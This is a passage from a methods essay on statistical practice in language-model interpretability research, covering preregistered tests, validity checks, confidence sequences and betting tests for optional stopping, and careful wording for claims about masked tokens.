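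Sion also shows what to do when a registered test fails. Its first experiment used a sealed test set once, and the method predicted both members of a pair correctly 2.0% of the time, against 19.5% for a simple comparison method. Sion reported the failure and labelled the next analysis exploratory. The appendix of *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists each registered analysis with its outcome, including one "not shown", and then the unregistered analyses, so readers can see which results carry more weight.

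### Checks that decide whether a result counts

Masking a token may have no effect because the experiment did not work. For example, the token may still have appeared under another spelling, or half the answers may have hit the length limit. The researcher should set the conditions for a valid run in advance, because if she judges validity after seeing the result, she can discard any result she dislikes.

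*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether a model's internal activity carries an instruction, such as "add" or "subtract", that can be moved from one problem to another. Quirke found a direction in the activity of a Qwen model that distinguished (a + b) × c from (a − b) × c, and added it while the model solved the opposite kind of problem. A run counted only if the model could solve enough of the problems normally, the prompts passed a check, and at least one intervention strength changed the output without breaking answers that should have stayed the same.

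All the checks passed, and the model switched to the other operation in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. The 95% upper limit for the true rate was 10.9%, well below the 30% Quirke had set in advance as the effect of interest. This is evidence against a large effect of this intervention. In one direction, however, the intervention hardly changed anything, so Quirke considers that null result weaker. An attempt with a Llama model failed before the intervention began, and Quirke counts it as no evidence either way.

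Suitable conditions for a token mask would be that the blocked token never appears in the output, nearly all answers finish, and the token appears often enough in normal answers for the mask to have the effect in question.

### Watching the results come in

A retest with 10,000 answers per token can take a long time, so the researcher will want to look at the results before it ends. Looking is harmless if it cannot affect when she stops. But if she tests a useless token at the 0.05 level five times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result, we calculate that her chance of a false finding is about 14%. With 20 looks it is about 25%.

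She can fix the number of answers and test only once, or use a method that remains valid however often she looks. Asiaee uses confidence sequences for this purpose. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 1 − δ probability that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version allows an error probability of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

at the n-th look. The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the total error is δ. This is a Bonferroni correction over looks instead of tokens, with smaller and smaller shares.

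For scores between 0 and 1, the interval extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the average. The difference between two right-or-wrong scores runs from −1 to +1, which doubles the width. In the two-stage example, with δ = 0.005, a drop would have to exceed 7.1 points after 10,000 problems, compared with 0.9 points for a single test at the planned end. The interval is so wide because the formula uses only the range of the differences, even though 90% of them are zero.

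A better version works like a series of bets. The researcher starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a third of her current capital on each discordant problem, betting that the mask did harm. A change from right to wrong multiplies her capital by 4/3, and a change from wrong to right multiplies it by 2/3. If the mask has no effect, both changes are equally likely and the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, her capital then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. She can therefore check it after every problem and report a finding as soon as it reaches 20, without raising the chance of a false finding above 5%.

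In the earlier example with 30 changes from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, her final capital would be (4/3)³⁰ × (2/3)¹⁵, or about 12.8. Unless it had reached 20 earlier, she could not reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, although McNemar's test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.018. The betting test needs stronger evidence because it lets her stop at any time. With twice as many changes in the same proportion, her capital would be about 164, enough to reject at the 0.05 level but less than the 200 required at the 0.005 level.

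Asiaee's version adjusts each stake to the results so far and builds an interval by betting against many possible values. In one paired comparison of two simplified networks, the estimated difference was −0.033. The interval was ±0.067 with the simple formula and ±0.016 with betting, so only the betting interval excluded zero. Betting reduced the number of runs needed to support a claim by a factor of 10 to 30. When Asiaee simulated a researcher who checks the results constantly, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs, which Asiaee reports as at or above the intended level throughout.

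The guarantee applies to one quantity chosen in advance. A researcher who monitors ten tokens must still divide the permitted error by ten. She must also draw the problems in random order from the kind her claim is about. She can drop an unpromising token at any time, since doing so cannot create a false finding.

### "Absolutely indispensable"

Jiang and colleagues describe their pillars in incompatible ways. In the appendix, they call the ten tokens "exploratory candidates" and warn against reading the seven on MATH-500 as independently confirmed discoveries. But in the main text, they say that a small subset of Rock Tokens is "absolutely indispensable" for the model's reasoning.

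The appendix is right, because none of the ten passed a correction for multiple testing and Jiang and colleagues did not retest any of them. The benchmark is "held-out", as the appendix says, in the sense that the model did not train on it, but the researchers used the same results to select the pillars and to measure their effects. Six of the ten are in the more stable half of the candidate list, but this does not confirm the effects of masking them, because stability here means how consistently the ranking by training loss selects a token.

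Even a successful retest would not justify calling a token "indispensable". If the estimated fall of 3.4 points for "certain" were exactly right, the model would still solve about 95% as many problems without the token as with it.

A proper retest, masking each of the seven MATH-500 pillars on 10,000 new problems, would take 70,000 answers, fewer than the 100,000 in a single run of the original screen on that benchmark. If 10% of problems were discordant, the retest could detect effects of about 1.1 points.

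### Publishing candidates

Researchers should still publish candidates that they lack the resources to retest. Another group may have more computing power or a better set of problems, and several weak screens of the same tokens can together provide useful evidence. A table with the accuracy change and p-value for each of the 200 tokens is far more valuable than a list of the best ten, because other researchers can choose their own shortlist and check for a shifted baseline.

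The main objection is that readers forget the label. A caveat in an appendix will not stop someone from citing "certain" as a pillar of reasoning, so the qualification should stand in the same sentence as the claim, including in the abstract. We suggest wording such as this:

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Significant in a screen only before correction | "Certain" is one of seven candidates from a screen of 200 tokens. None was significant after correction. |
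| Significant in a screen after correction | Masking "certain" lowered accuracy in a screen of 200 tokens, after correction. We have not retested it. |
| Significant with new answers to the same problems | Masking "certain" lowers this model's accuracy on these 500 problems. |
| Not significant in a planned test on new problems | The effect of "certain" is unconfirmed. (Give the estimate and its interval.) |
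| Significant in a planned test on new problems | Masking "certain" lowers this model's accuracy on problems of this kind. |
| Significant in planned tests on other benchmarks or models | The same claim, with each benchmark and model named. |

None of these sentences explains why the token matters. Quirke calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it reliably damages that behaviour, and notes that this does not show what information the component carries. In one example, removing an attention head impaired a model's arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the head's activity repaired most of the damage. But moving that activity from an addition problem to a subtraction problem did not make the model add. Similarly, a researcher who has confirmed that masking "certain" lowers accuracy would need a different experiment to show that the model uses the word to choose between lines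 of reasoning.
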